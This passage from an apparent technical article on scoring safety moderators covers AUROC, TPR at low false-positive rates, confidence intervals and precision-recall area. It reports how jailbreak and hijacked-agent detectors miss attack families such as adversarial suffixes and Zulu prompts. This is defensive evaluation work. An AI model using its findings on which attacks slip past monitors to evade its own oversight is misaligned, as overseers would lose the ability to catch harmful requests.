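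p = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)).

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses this formula with the labels U and S, after checking that each letter is a single token in every model tested. The models in *Granite Guardian* (2024) answer "Yes" for unsafe and "No" for safe, but a vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space before it. If so, the evaluator should add up the probabilities of each label's variants before dividing.

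Since p depends only on *u* − *s* and rises with it, ranking prompts by *u* − *s* gives the same AUROC as ranking by p. Storing *u* − *s* is safer because, when a guard is very confident, p can round to exactly 1 for many prompts and create ties between scores that were different.

*TWGuard* (2026) describes a scoring method that needs only the probability of the word the guard wrote. The score is that probability if the word is "unsafe", and one minus that probability if the word is "safe". This matches the formula above when the two labels together have nearly all the probability, which Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues found to be typical of their models in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025). When other words have a larger share, the method can reverse the order of two prompts. Suppose the guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.48, "unsafe" 0.32 and other words 0.20 for one prompt, and "safe" 0.35,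 "unsafe" 0.45 and other words 0.20 for another. The *TWGuard* method scores the first prompt, judged safe, at 0.52 and the second, judged unsafe, at 0.45, while the formula gives 0.40 and 0.56.

Two evaluators can get different AUROCs from the same guard if they compute its scores differently. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) compares several ways of turning Llama Guard's token probabilities into scores for its hazard categories. On a synthetic dataset, Llama Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.756 with conditional probabilities and 0.824 with a method that adds up probability across the model's possible outputs.

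Some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chegini and colleagues let these guards finish reasoning, then read the two logits at the verdict token. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning, so an earlier reading would have given a very different score. They also asked models to state their confidence in words. On several datasets, these stated scores detected nothing at an FPR of 1%, and token probabilities did much better overall.

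A conversation or an agent's activity log contains many steps, so the evaluator also needs a rule for combining their scores. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. With Llama 3.3 70B as the monitor, they scored each log by the highest probability of "true" at any step. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, they counted the flagged steps, a much coarser score. Llama's AUROC was 0.856 on the AgentDrift benchmark and 0.930 on AgentDojo, while Sonnet's was 0.817 and 0.934. Because the models differ as well as the scores, these figures do not isolate the effect of counting.

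### Verdicts, ties and failed outputs

A moderator that gives only verdicts has one TPR and one FPR, which is a single point on the graph. The area under the straight lines from that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. Software will report this as an AUROC if the evaluator supplies verdicts instead of scores. The other points on the lines show the rates the operator would get by randomly ignoring some flags or randomly blocking some of the prompts that passed, rather than by changing a threshold.

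The area computed from yes-or-no flags is usually smaller than the AUROC from the full scores. AlignmentCheck's built-in rule flags a log if any step looks wrong. With Llama 3.3 on AgentDrift, it flagged 84.7% of the attacked logs and 22.1% of the others. This gives an area of 0.813, compared with 0.856 from the probabilities. A judge that answers only yes or no has the same limitation, but Biswas avoided it by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the judge's next token.

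Evaluators also need a rule for outputs that contain no usable score. Fomin tried a judge prompt that asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason first, but on adversarial inputs the text always ended before the verdict. Biswas dropped a few judge scores that were not finite numbers, apparently 16 of 794 in the jailbreak set. AlignmentCheck counts an unreadable answer as a flag. Abbasi and colleagues also counted 174 refusals by Claude on AgentDojo as flags, and found that excluding them would have lowered the FPR from 3.8% to 2.8%.

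Dropping failures is harmless only if they are unrelated to whether the prompt is an attack. Suppose 5% of attacks and no benign prompts cause a failure, and AUROC on the rest is 0.90. If the deployed system blocks failed inputs, the evaluator should give them the highest score, which makes AUROC 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.905. If the system lets them through, they should get the lowest score, which makes AUROC 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. In either case, the evaluator should report the number of failures in each class.

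### The rank formula

Once every prompt has a score, the evaluator can calculate AUROC without drawing the curve. Sort all the scores from lowest to highest and number them from 1. With *n* attacks and *m* benign prompts, let R be the sum of the attacks' ranks. Then

AUROC = (R − *n*(*n* + 1)/2) / (*nm*).

The nine prompts from the earlier example have these ranks:

| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
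| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | benign | benign | benign | attack | benign | attack | benign | attack | attack |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The attacks' ranks sum to R = 4 + 6 + 8 + 9 = 27. Subtracting 4 × 5 / 2 = 10 leaves 17, and 17/20 is 0.85, as before. The formula works because an attack's rank is the number of prompts that score below it, plus one for the attack itself. That count includes one attack for the lowest-scoring attack, two for the next, and so on up to *n*. Subtracting 1 + 2 + … + *n* therefore leaves the number of pairs in which an attack outscores a benign prompt, known as the Mann–Whitney U statistic. Sorting is also much faster than comparing every pair, since Fomin's 105,034 prompts form about 2.7 billion attack–benign pairs.

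Tied scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. If the only scores are the verdicts at the 0.5 threshold, the five unflagged prompts each get rank 3 and the four flagged prompts each get rank 7.5. Then R = 3 + 3 × 7.5 = 25.5, and the formula gives 0.775, the same value as counting pairs. A program that ranks tied scores in file order would return 0.95 if the attacks came last in the file and 0.60 if they came first.

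### Pooled and separate AUROCs

An evaluator with several attack families can calculate an AUROC for each family and perhaps average them, or pool all the scores and calculate a single AUROC. If every family shares the same benign prompts, the pooled AUROC is the size-weighted average described earlier. But each dataset often has its own benign prompts, and pooling then adds pairs in which the attack comes from one dataset and the benign prompt from another. These pairs can push the pooled AUROC above or below the AUROC of every individual dataset.

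Suppose set A has 90 attacks and 10 benign prompts, and set B has 10 attacks and 90 benign prompts. The moderator scores everything in A above everything in B, and its scores within each set are random.

| Attacks from | Benign prompts from | Pairs | Pairs in which the attack scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 900 | 450 |
| A | B | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| B | A | 100 | 0 |
| B | B | 900 | 450 |
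| Both | Both | 10,000 | 9,000 |

AUROC is 0.5 within each set and 0.90 when the sets are pooled. The moderator only distinguishes the sets and can't recognise attacks, just like a moderator that relied entirely on dataset shortcuts.

Pooling can also lower AUROC. Suppose that in one set every attack scores 0.4 and every benign prompt 0.1, while in an equally large set the scores are 0.9 and 0.6. AUROC is 1.0 within each set. In the pool, the attacks at 0.4 score below the benign prompts at 0.6, which reverses a quarter of the pairs, so AUROC falls to 0.75. Each set has a threshold that separates attacks from benign prompts perfectly, but no single threshold does so for both. The AUROCs within the sets are more relevant to an operator who can set a separate threshold for each source of text, while an operator with one threshold for everything will face the problem reflected in the pooled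 AUROC.

Biswas's results for ProtectAI-v2, one of the three detectors, resemble the first example. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts, the detector flagged 31% of documents containing a hidden instruction to change the model's behaviour and 40% of documents of the same kind without one. The 31% rate is therefore not evidence of partial success. The AUROC between the two groups of documents was 0.424.

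Averaging the AUROCs within datasets avoids cross-dataset pairs, but it leaves out any dataset that has only one class. For a probe on features extracted from Llama's activations by a second network, Fomin reports a pooled AUROC of 0.838 over all 17 datasets, and a mean of 0.867 over the mixed datasets alone. (The two calculations also used slightly different training settings.)

An average can also hide a low AUROC on one family. In the Llama-3 tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the linear probe's mean AUROC over twelve families was 0.938, but its AUROC was 0.586 on the suffix family SAA and averaged 0.970 on the other eleven. One remedy is a power mean, which *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes for toxicity classifiers. The power mean raises each AUROC to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. A negative *p* gives the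 lowest values more influence. If the other eleven families each had an AUROC of 0.970, using *p* = −5 would lower the probe's mean from 0.938 to about 0.85. The result depends on *p*, so reporting the lowest family's AUROC next to the plain mean is easier to interpret.

### Subgroup and cross-group AUCs

Instead of mixing the pairs within and across sets, an evaluator can report them separately. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, devised a way to do this for classifiers that score online comments for toxicity. Such classifiers sometimes gave high scores to harmless comments merely because they mentioned a group that people often insult. The researchers called the comments mentioning one identity the subgroup and all other comments the background, and calculated three AUCs:

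- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless ones from the subgroup. A low value predicts false alarms in the subgroup.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the background with toxic ones from the subgroup. A low value predicts misses in the subgroup.

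Two versions of Perspective API's toxicity model were tested on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates. For sentences containing the word "homosexual", the older version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. It could tell toxic from harmless sentences when both contained the word, but more often than not it scored a harmless sentence with the word above a toxic one without it. The newer version, whose developers had tried to reduce this bias, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. On real comments, the improvement appeared mainly in short ones.

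The method carries over to attack families if the subgroup is a kind of text, such as emails. Subgroup AUC then compares emails containing injections with ordinary emails. BPSN AUC compares attacks in other formats with ordinary emails, and BNSP AUC compares the email injections with benign prompts in other formats. The two pooling examples look like this, with the higher-scoring set as the subgroup:

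| Example | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | AUC within the background | Pooled AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores within each set | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Perfect ranking within each set | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The pooled AUROC is the average of the other four figures, weighted by the number of pairs used to compute each. In both examples, the BPSN AUC of 0 shows that the benign prompts in the subgroup score too high, and the subgroup AUC shows whether the moderator can recognise attacks within the subgroup.

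The usual per-family AUROC compares a family's attacks with a shared benign set, which makes it a kind of BNSP AUC. It can be high because the moderator reacts to the attacks' format. Calculating the other two figures requires benign prompts in the same format as the attacks, such as harmless role-play for a role-play family.

AUCs do not change when a shift in scores is too small to put benign prompts above attacks. Borkan and colleagues propose the average equality gap to measure such shifts. For attacks, it is 0.5 minus the probability that a random attack from the background scores higher than one from the subgroup. The gap is 0 when neither group tends to score higher. It approaches −0.5 when the subgroup's attacks almost always score lower, so they would be the first attacks missed as the threshold rises.

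### Confidence intervals

A different sample of prompts would give a different AUROC. DeLong's method, a standard formula from 1988, estimates how different. For each attack, calculate the share of benign prompts that score below it, and for each benign prompt, the share of attacks that score above it (ties count half). Both sets of shares average to the AUROC, and its variance is approximately

V/*n* + W/*m*,

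where V is the variance of the attacks' shares and W that of the benign prompts' shares. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this number on either side.

For the nine prompts, the attacks' shares are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the benign prompts' shares are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. This gives V = 0.037 and W = 0.050, so the variance is 0.0092 + 0.0100 and the interval is 0.85 ± 0.27. Its upper end is 1.12, but AUROC cannot exceed 1. Calculating the interval on the log-odds of AUROC and converting back gives 0.40 to 0.98, which is still wide because nine prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

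In Tehabsim and colleagues' Vicuna results, the detector MTK had an AUROC of 0.866 both on 500 Zulu prompts and on 19 persuasive paraphrases written by GPT-3.5. Assuming 500 benign prompts, an approximation from Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives a margin of error of about 0.02 for the Zulu prompts and 0.10 for the paraphrases.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation and also works for statistics without a convenient formula. The evaluator draws *n* attacks at random from the *n* in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then draws *m* benign prompts in the same way, recalculates AUROC, and repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Biswas resampled only the attacks, which is enough for a miss rate, but an AUROC interval also requires resampling the benign prompts. In the nine-prompt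 example, the benign prompts contribute more than half of the variance.

Neither the bootstrap nor DeLong's method gives a usable confidence interval when the measured AUROC is exactly 1. Every resample also gives 1 and DeLong's variance estimate is 0, so the interval has zero width even if the test contained only ten prompts.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so resampling the prompts is enough to capture its sampling error. TPR at a chosen threshold also varies with the data used to set that threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore resamples only the prompts for AUROC, but both the prompts and the random draws of data for TPR.

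A narrow confidence interval can overstate certainty about new kinds of data. Fomin's pooled AUROC of 0.912 has a narrow DeLong interval, 0.911 to 0.915, because there are so many prompts. That interval applies only to new prompts from the same 17 datasets. For an eighteenth dataset, the relevant sample size is closer to 17, and the probe's accuracy on those 17 ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their bootstrap intervals do not cover unseen kinds of jailbreak.

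AUROC also varies with random choices made in building the moderator, such as MTK's random draw of reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with about 50 random seeds, the seed in MTK's released configuration ranked second by mean AUROC for Llama-2 and first for the other three models. They do not infer why MTK's developers chose those seeds, but a typical draw would have scored lower. Abbasi and colleagues, who had several training runs of one detector, accounted for similar variation by picking one run at random in each bootstrap repetition.

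### Differences between moderators and repeated requests

When two moderators score the same prompts, a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so part of the sampling error is common to both AUROCs and cancels in the difference. A paired bootstrap uses this by drawing one set of prompts in each repetition, calculating both AUROCs on it and recording the difference.

Abbasi and colleagues compared AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 3.3, with a logistic regression based on which tools an agent called and how it behaved. On AgentDrift, the regression had an AUROC of 0.879 (95% interval 0.862 to 0.895) and AlignmentCheck had 0.856 (0.837 to 0.874). The intervals overlap, and treating the two results as independent would give a difference of 0.023 ± 0.025, a range that includes zero. The paired interval for the difference is 0.002 to 0.043, which barely excludes zero, so the regression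 probably ranks these logs slightly better.

DeLong's formula and the ordinary bootstrap both assume that the prompts are independent, but variants of one request are correlated, as are near-duplicates. With *k* variants of each request and a correlation *r* between their results, the attacks' contribution to the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. If 500 attacks consist of 50 requests with ten variants each and *r* is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the attacks carry about as much information as 91 independent ones.

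The remedy is to resample requests instead of prompts, and to include all the variants of a request each time it is drawn. Abbasi and colleagues similarly resampled tasks in AgentDojo, whose 2,686 logs come from only 117 user tasks. They labelled a result borderline if its significance depended on whether they resampled tasks or logs. Benign prompts that share a template should also be resampled as a group, and a harmless rewrite of an attack should stay in the same group as the original.

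The 500 released SAA prompts all contain the same request, so they can't be resampled by request. Treating them as independent is wrong, but doing so gives a margin of error of about 0.02 for MTK's AUROC on Vicuna. The AUROC dropped by about four times that much on the replacement set, which has 850 different requests.

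## Why a high AUROC can go with low detection

An operator who can accept false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts uses only the far left of the ROC curve. AUROC averages TPR over every FPR from 0% to 100% with equal weight, so FPRs below 1% get a hundredth of the total weight. A moderator can therefore have a low TPR in that range and still have an excellent AUROC.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) raised this objection about classifiers that guess whether an example was in a model's training data. One simple classifier was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but at an FPR of 0.1% it found none of the training examples. More than half of its AUROC came from FPRs above 50%, which are useless in practice.

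### The lowest TPR that an AUROC allows

Suppose a moderator has an AUROC of A, and its TPR is *t* when its FPR is α. TPR never falls as FPR rises, so the curve is at most *t* high to the left of α and at most 1 high to the right. The area under it is therefore at most α*t* + (1 − α). Setting A ≤ α*t* + (1 − α) and solving for *t* gives

*t* ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/α.

If the right-hand side is negative, the lowest possible TPR is 0. With an AUROC of 0.99, the TPR at an FPR of 5% must be at least 1 − 0.01/0.05, or 80%. At an FPR of 1%, the lowest possible TPR is 1 − 0.01/0.01, or 0%.

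In the worst case, a few hard-benign prompts outscore every attack. Suppose that ten of 1,000 benign prompts do so, and that every attack outscores the other 990. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags all ten of those benign prompts. Because such a curve is possible, raising the bound requires an assumption about the curve's shape.

AUROC can also make a moderator look worse than it is at low FPRs. If half the attacks score above every benign prompt and the other half score below them all, the moderator can catch half the attacks with no false alarms, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random scores.

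### What normally distributed scores would give

Most score distributions are less extreme than these. A common textbook model assumes that attack scores and benign scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the attack scores are higher by *d* standard deviations. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

A = Φ(*d*/√2) and TPR = Φ(*d* − *z*),

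where *z* is 1.645 for an FPR of 5% and 2.326 for an FPR of 1%. For an AUROC of 0.942, *d* is 2.22, and the TPR at 5% FPR is Φ(2.22 − 1.645), or about 0.72. The gap between this model and the guaranteed minimum is wide except at the highest AUROCs.

| AUROC | Lowest possible TPR at 5% FPR | Normal model, 5% FPR | Lowest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Normal model, 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
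| 0.90 | 0% | 57% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 95% | 0% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 99.7% | 90% | 98% |

A reader who takes an AUROC of 0.95 to mean good detection at low FPRs is assuming something like the normal model. Measured curves often don't fit that model. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) reports that measured curves quite commonly dip below the diagonal near one end, where the classifier does worse than chance.

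### Detection by attack family

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how far jailbreak detectors fall short of what their AUROCs suggest. They tested MTK, the linear probe and two other detectors that read a language model's internals: GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of reference prompts, and HiddenDetect, which analyses hidden states (the activations passed from layer to layer). The perplexity filter was a baseline. They ran each detector with four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against the twelve attack families.

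The results below use their ToxicChat thresholds, set for an FPR of 5%, because thresholds set on curated instructions produced too many false alarms on real traffic. The table gives MTK's AUROC and TPR for six of the larger families, and the average over all twelve. The last row gives the realised FPR on the 500 held-out ToxicChat prompts.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
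| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAA | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| JailJudge | 0.895 / 54.8% | 0.976 / 87.6% | 0.918 / 55.0% | 0.923 / 51.2% |
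| PAIR | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |
| Realised FPR | 5.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

On Llama-2, MTK detected 11% of the suffix family SAA, while the normal model predicts 72%. On Llama-3, it detected one SAA prompt in 500, while the model predicts 63%. The actual FPR on Llama-3 was only 3.2%, but the normal model still predicts 55% detection at that rate. AUROC also ranked the families in the wrong order on Llama-2, where SAA had a higher AUROC than JailJudge but MTK detected almost five times as large a share of JailJudge.

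Many smooth ROC curves get steadily flatter as FPR rises, whatever the distributions behind them. Any such curve with an AUROC of 0.942 would have a TPR of at least 43% at an FPR of 5%. The Llama-2 curve for SAA falls below that, so it fits neither this pattern nor the normal model. It must be nearly flat at first and then climb steeply.

At an FPR of 5.4%, or 27 false alarms among the 500 benign prompts, MTK flagged 57 of the 500 SAA prompts. At 7.6%, or 38 false alarms, it flagged all 500. The other 443 attacks therefore scored between the 27th and 38th highest-scoring benign prompts. AUROC is high because these attacks outscored more than 92% of the benign prompts, but they fell just short of the threshold.

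A TPR measured on such a steep stretch of the curve is sensitive to small shifts in the threshold. The standard error of a 5% rate measured on 500 prompts is about one percentage point, so a different sample of benign prompts could plausibly have moved the threshold far enough to change the result from 11% to nearly 100%. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish cases like this from misses that persist when the threshold shifts slightly, such as SAA on Llama-3.

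The replacement set, with 850 different requests, gave nearly the same TPRs as the released SAA prompts, 0.112 on Llama-2 and 0.007 on Llama-3. SAA's scores therefore probably didn't cluster because the released prompts all contain the same request. When the researchers removed the suffixes and kept the requests, MTK detected 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. On Llama-2, detection rose from 11.2% to 93.5% while AUROC rose only from 0.940 to 0.979, so an evaluator looking at AUROC alone would have seen a modest improvement.

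The problem extended beyond MTK and SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and language model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or higher and a TPR below 20%. Without SAA, nine still did, eight of them because of the Zulu prompts.

### Detection at 1% FPR

With a budget of 1%, detection was much lower. The table shows averages over the twelve families for two of the four language models.

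| Detector | AUROC, Llama-2 | TPR at 5% | TPR at 1% | AUROC, Llama-3 | TPR at 5% | TPR at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 0.935 | 0.570 | 0.125 | 0.962 | 0.742 | 0.174 |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 0.697 | 0.220 | 0.947 | 0.646 | 0.200 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 0.488 | 0.079 | 0.591 | 0.085 | 0.012 |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.705 | 0.363 | 0.938 | 0.683 | 0.416 |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 0.252 | 0.171 | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.160 |

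The probe's mean TPR of 0.416 on Llama-3 was the highest of any internal detector on any of the four models. MTK had a higher AUROC than the probe on Llama-3 and a higher mean TPR at 5% FPR, but at 1% its mean TPR was less than half the probe's. On Llama-2, even the perplexity filter had a higher mean TPR than MTK at a target FPR of 1%, and its realised FPR was lower (0.6% against 1.4%). Nearly half of the filter's mean TPR came from SAA prompts, all of which it detected.

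The internal detectors missed nearly all SAA prompts at this budget. The best of the 16 detector-model combinations, GradSafe on Vicuna, caught 9.8% of them. MTK on Mistral caught every SAA prompt at the 5% budget but only 0.2% at the 1% budget.

These figures are reported to three decimals but are less precise than that. A 1% budget allows five false alarms among 500 benign prompts, and the internal detectors' actual FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. The detectors are also only loosely comparable, because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect, and had to adapt GradSafe for every model except Llama-2. They state that the results are not a ranking of the detectors. None of the five is a fine-tuned guard model, so the results do not show how common such gaps are for Llama Guard and similar models, although the mathematical bound applies to every moderator.

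### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish two failures that result in a low TPR. In a ranking failure, AUROC is also low because the detector does not generally score the attack family above benign prompts. The probe's AUROC of 0.586 for SAA on Llama-3 and HiddenDetect's 0.090 are examples. In an operating-point failure, AUROC is high, but the attacks score below the threshold that keeps false alarms within the budget. MTK fails in this way on SAA with both Llama models.

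Moving the threshold can fix an operating-point failure within the FPR budget if the operator has set it in the wrong place, but here it is already where the budget requires it to be. Lowering it would catch SAA on Llama-2 at an FPR of about 7.6%, which may be acceptable to an operator who had planned for 5% but not to one who had planned for 1%. The second operator needs a remedy that changes the order of the highest-scoring prompts. In that sense, this operating-point failure is also a ranking failure, confined to the part of the ranking that barely affects AUROC.

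### How reference prompts change detection

MTK's scores depend on a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. At each layer of the language model, MTK sorts the references by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and calculates the average position of the *k* nearest benign references:

r = (*k* + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m*ₖ*)/*k*,

where m*ⱼ* is the number of malicious references that are closer than the *j*-th nearest benign one. If the six closest references are benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious, benign, and *k* is 3, the benign ones are in positions 1, 3 and 6, and r is 3.33. An outlier detector then checks whether the sequence of r values across layers is unusual for a benign prompt.

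A sequence can be unusual without having many malicious references nearby. On the two Llama models and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references ahead of their benign neighbours than ordinary benign prompts did, but they had more on Mistral, where MTK detected SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues conclude that MTK detects departures from the benign pattern rather than measuring maliciousness directly.

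Detection was also unstable across the 50 or so runs with different random seeds. In every run, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had a TPR below 20% at the 5% budget. Detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30%, while average AUROC changed little. The range was the same when the researchers redrew only the reference bank. They caution that the variation between banks did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling prompts, so the bank may not be the main source of the instability.

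They then replaced 200 malicious references in the bank with prompts that resembled SAA but did not appear in the SAA test set. As a control, they replaced the same references with other, ordinary malicious prompts. After each change, they refitted the outlier detector and reset the threshold to 5%. Each figure is an average over three banks.

| Language model | SAA TPR: original / control / SAA-like | Mean TPR, other eleven families: original / control / SAA-like |
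| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 0.040 / 0.000 / 0.706 | 0.610 / 0.555 / 0.564 |
| Llama-3 | 0.002 / 0.002 / 1.000 | 0.785 / 0.789 / 0.727 |
| Mistral | 0.438 / 0.357 / 0.324 | 0.472 / 0.417 / 0.095 |
| Vicuna | 0.011 / 0.009 / 1.000 | 0.563 / 0.559 / 0.492 |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like references raised detection of SAA from about 1% or less to 100%, but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven percentage points. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell about as much in the control, so the loss there probably comes from removing the old references rather than adding the new ones. On Mistral, the change made everything worse. Because of these losses, an evaluator who adds examples of a missed attack has to measure all the families again afterwards.

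The references also affected AUROC. The Llama-2 bank contained three malformed entries that often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 draws of the bank, SAA's AUROC rose with the number of such entries (a rank correlation of 0.83), and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered it. Part of the AUROC of 0.942 therefore came from the malformed entries. The researchers traced this effect only on Llama-2, and it had little influence on TPR at 5%.

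### Measures for low false-positive rates

The most direct alternative to AUROC is the TPR at a fixed FPR that the operator could accept. Carlini and colleagues recommend it for membership inference, at FPRs such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) does too. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting TPR at 1% FPR for each attack family, and also at 5% FPR for comparison with earlier work.

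The main weakness of reporting TPR at a fixed FPR is that it describes only one point on the curve. An evaluator who reported only MTK's TPR at 5% FPR would not know that SAA detection on Llama-2 jumps just above that FPR. Measuring TPR at a low FPR also requires many benign prompts. At an FPR of 0.1%, 1,000 benign prompts allow only one false alarm, so the result depends on the scores of one or two prompts.

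Partial AUROC is instead the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 to a chosen limit. Dividing it by that limit gives the average TPR over the range. For the nine prompts in the earlier example, TPR is 2/4 at every FPR below 1/5, so the partial area up to 1/5 is 0.1 and the average TPR is 0.5. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, reports both partial AUROC and TPR at low FPR, and argues that partial AUROC is more stable.

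The choice of FPR limit can change the conclusion. For SAA on Llama-2, the average TPR up to an FPR of 5% cannot exceed 0.114. Up to an FPR of 10%, it must be between 0.27 and 0.52, because the wider FPR range includes the jump in TPR. Papers should also state how they scale the area. Some software rescales it so that random scores give 0.5 and perfect scores give 1. On that scale, an average TPR of 0.114 up to an FPR of 5% becomes 0.55, which looks much better.

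Researchers can plot FPR on a logarithmic axis to show the whole curve without choosing an FPR limit. FPRs from 0.1% to 1% take up a third of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.1% to 100%, but less than a hundredth of a linear one. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers always to publish such a plot, even when they also report the TPR at one FPR. A logarithmic axis cannot show an FPR of zero, so with 500 benign prompts the plot starts at one false alarm, or 0.2%.

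*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes the concentrated ROC plot, which stretches the FPR axis more gently. With one common setting, FPRs from 0% to 50% fill 97% of the width. FPRs below 1% get about 7%, which is probably still too little for a moderator with a strict limit on false positives.

### Precision-recall area

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (TPR), and the area under it, like AUROC, summarizes all thresholds in one number. Many researchers prefer precision-recall curves when one class is much rarer than the other, but they do not always mean the same thing when they say so.

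Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, argued that ROC curves can look too optimistic when positives are rare. With many negatives, a large increase in false positives barely changes the FPR but sharply reduces precision. They also proved that if one classifier's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the same is true of its precision-recall curve, and vice versa. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank the classifiers differently only when the curves cross.

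Their example of such a disagreement has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One classifier ranks more than half of the positives at the very top, so its precision-recall area is 0.514, while its AUROC is 0.813. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of 0.038. An operator who can tolerate few false positives would want the first.

Davis and Goadrich also warn against joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines, although doing so is correct for ROC curves. In one extreme case, straight lines gave an area under the curve of 0.50 when the correct value was 0.031.

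Saito and Rehmsmeier argued for the precision-recall plot in biology. They compared two sets of 20 items, one with ten positives and one with five. TPR was 0.6 and FPR 0.4 in both, but precision was 0.60 in the first and 0.33 in the second. In their view, readers of a ROC plot can overlook this difference, while precision directly measures the share of flagged items that are truly positive.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than AUROC whenever classes are imbalanced. They show that the two measures weight mistakes differently. AUROC can be calculated by setting the threshold at each attack's score in turn, averaging the resulting FPRs and subtracting the average from 1. Precision-recall area also averages over the attacks, but it divides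 each FPR by the share of all prompts flagged at that threshold, so each false alarm counts for more when the moderator flags few prompts.

Among the nine prompts, two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. The benign prompt at 0.70 ranks directly above the attack at 0.60, and the benign prompt at 0.40 ranks directly above the attack at 0.30. Swapping either pair corrects one of the 20 comparisons.

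| Ranking | AUROC | Precision-recall area | TPR with no false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.85 | 0.854 | 2/4 |
| Upper pair swapped | 0.90 | 0.917 | 3/4 |
| Lower pair swapped | 0.90 | 0.888 | 2/4 |

Correcting either misranked pair raises AUROC by the same amount. Correcting the higher-scoring pair raises the area under the precision-recall curve more, and it is the only correction that helps an operator who can accept no false alarms.

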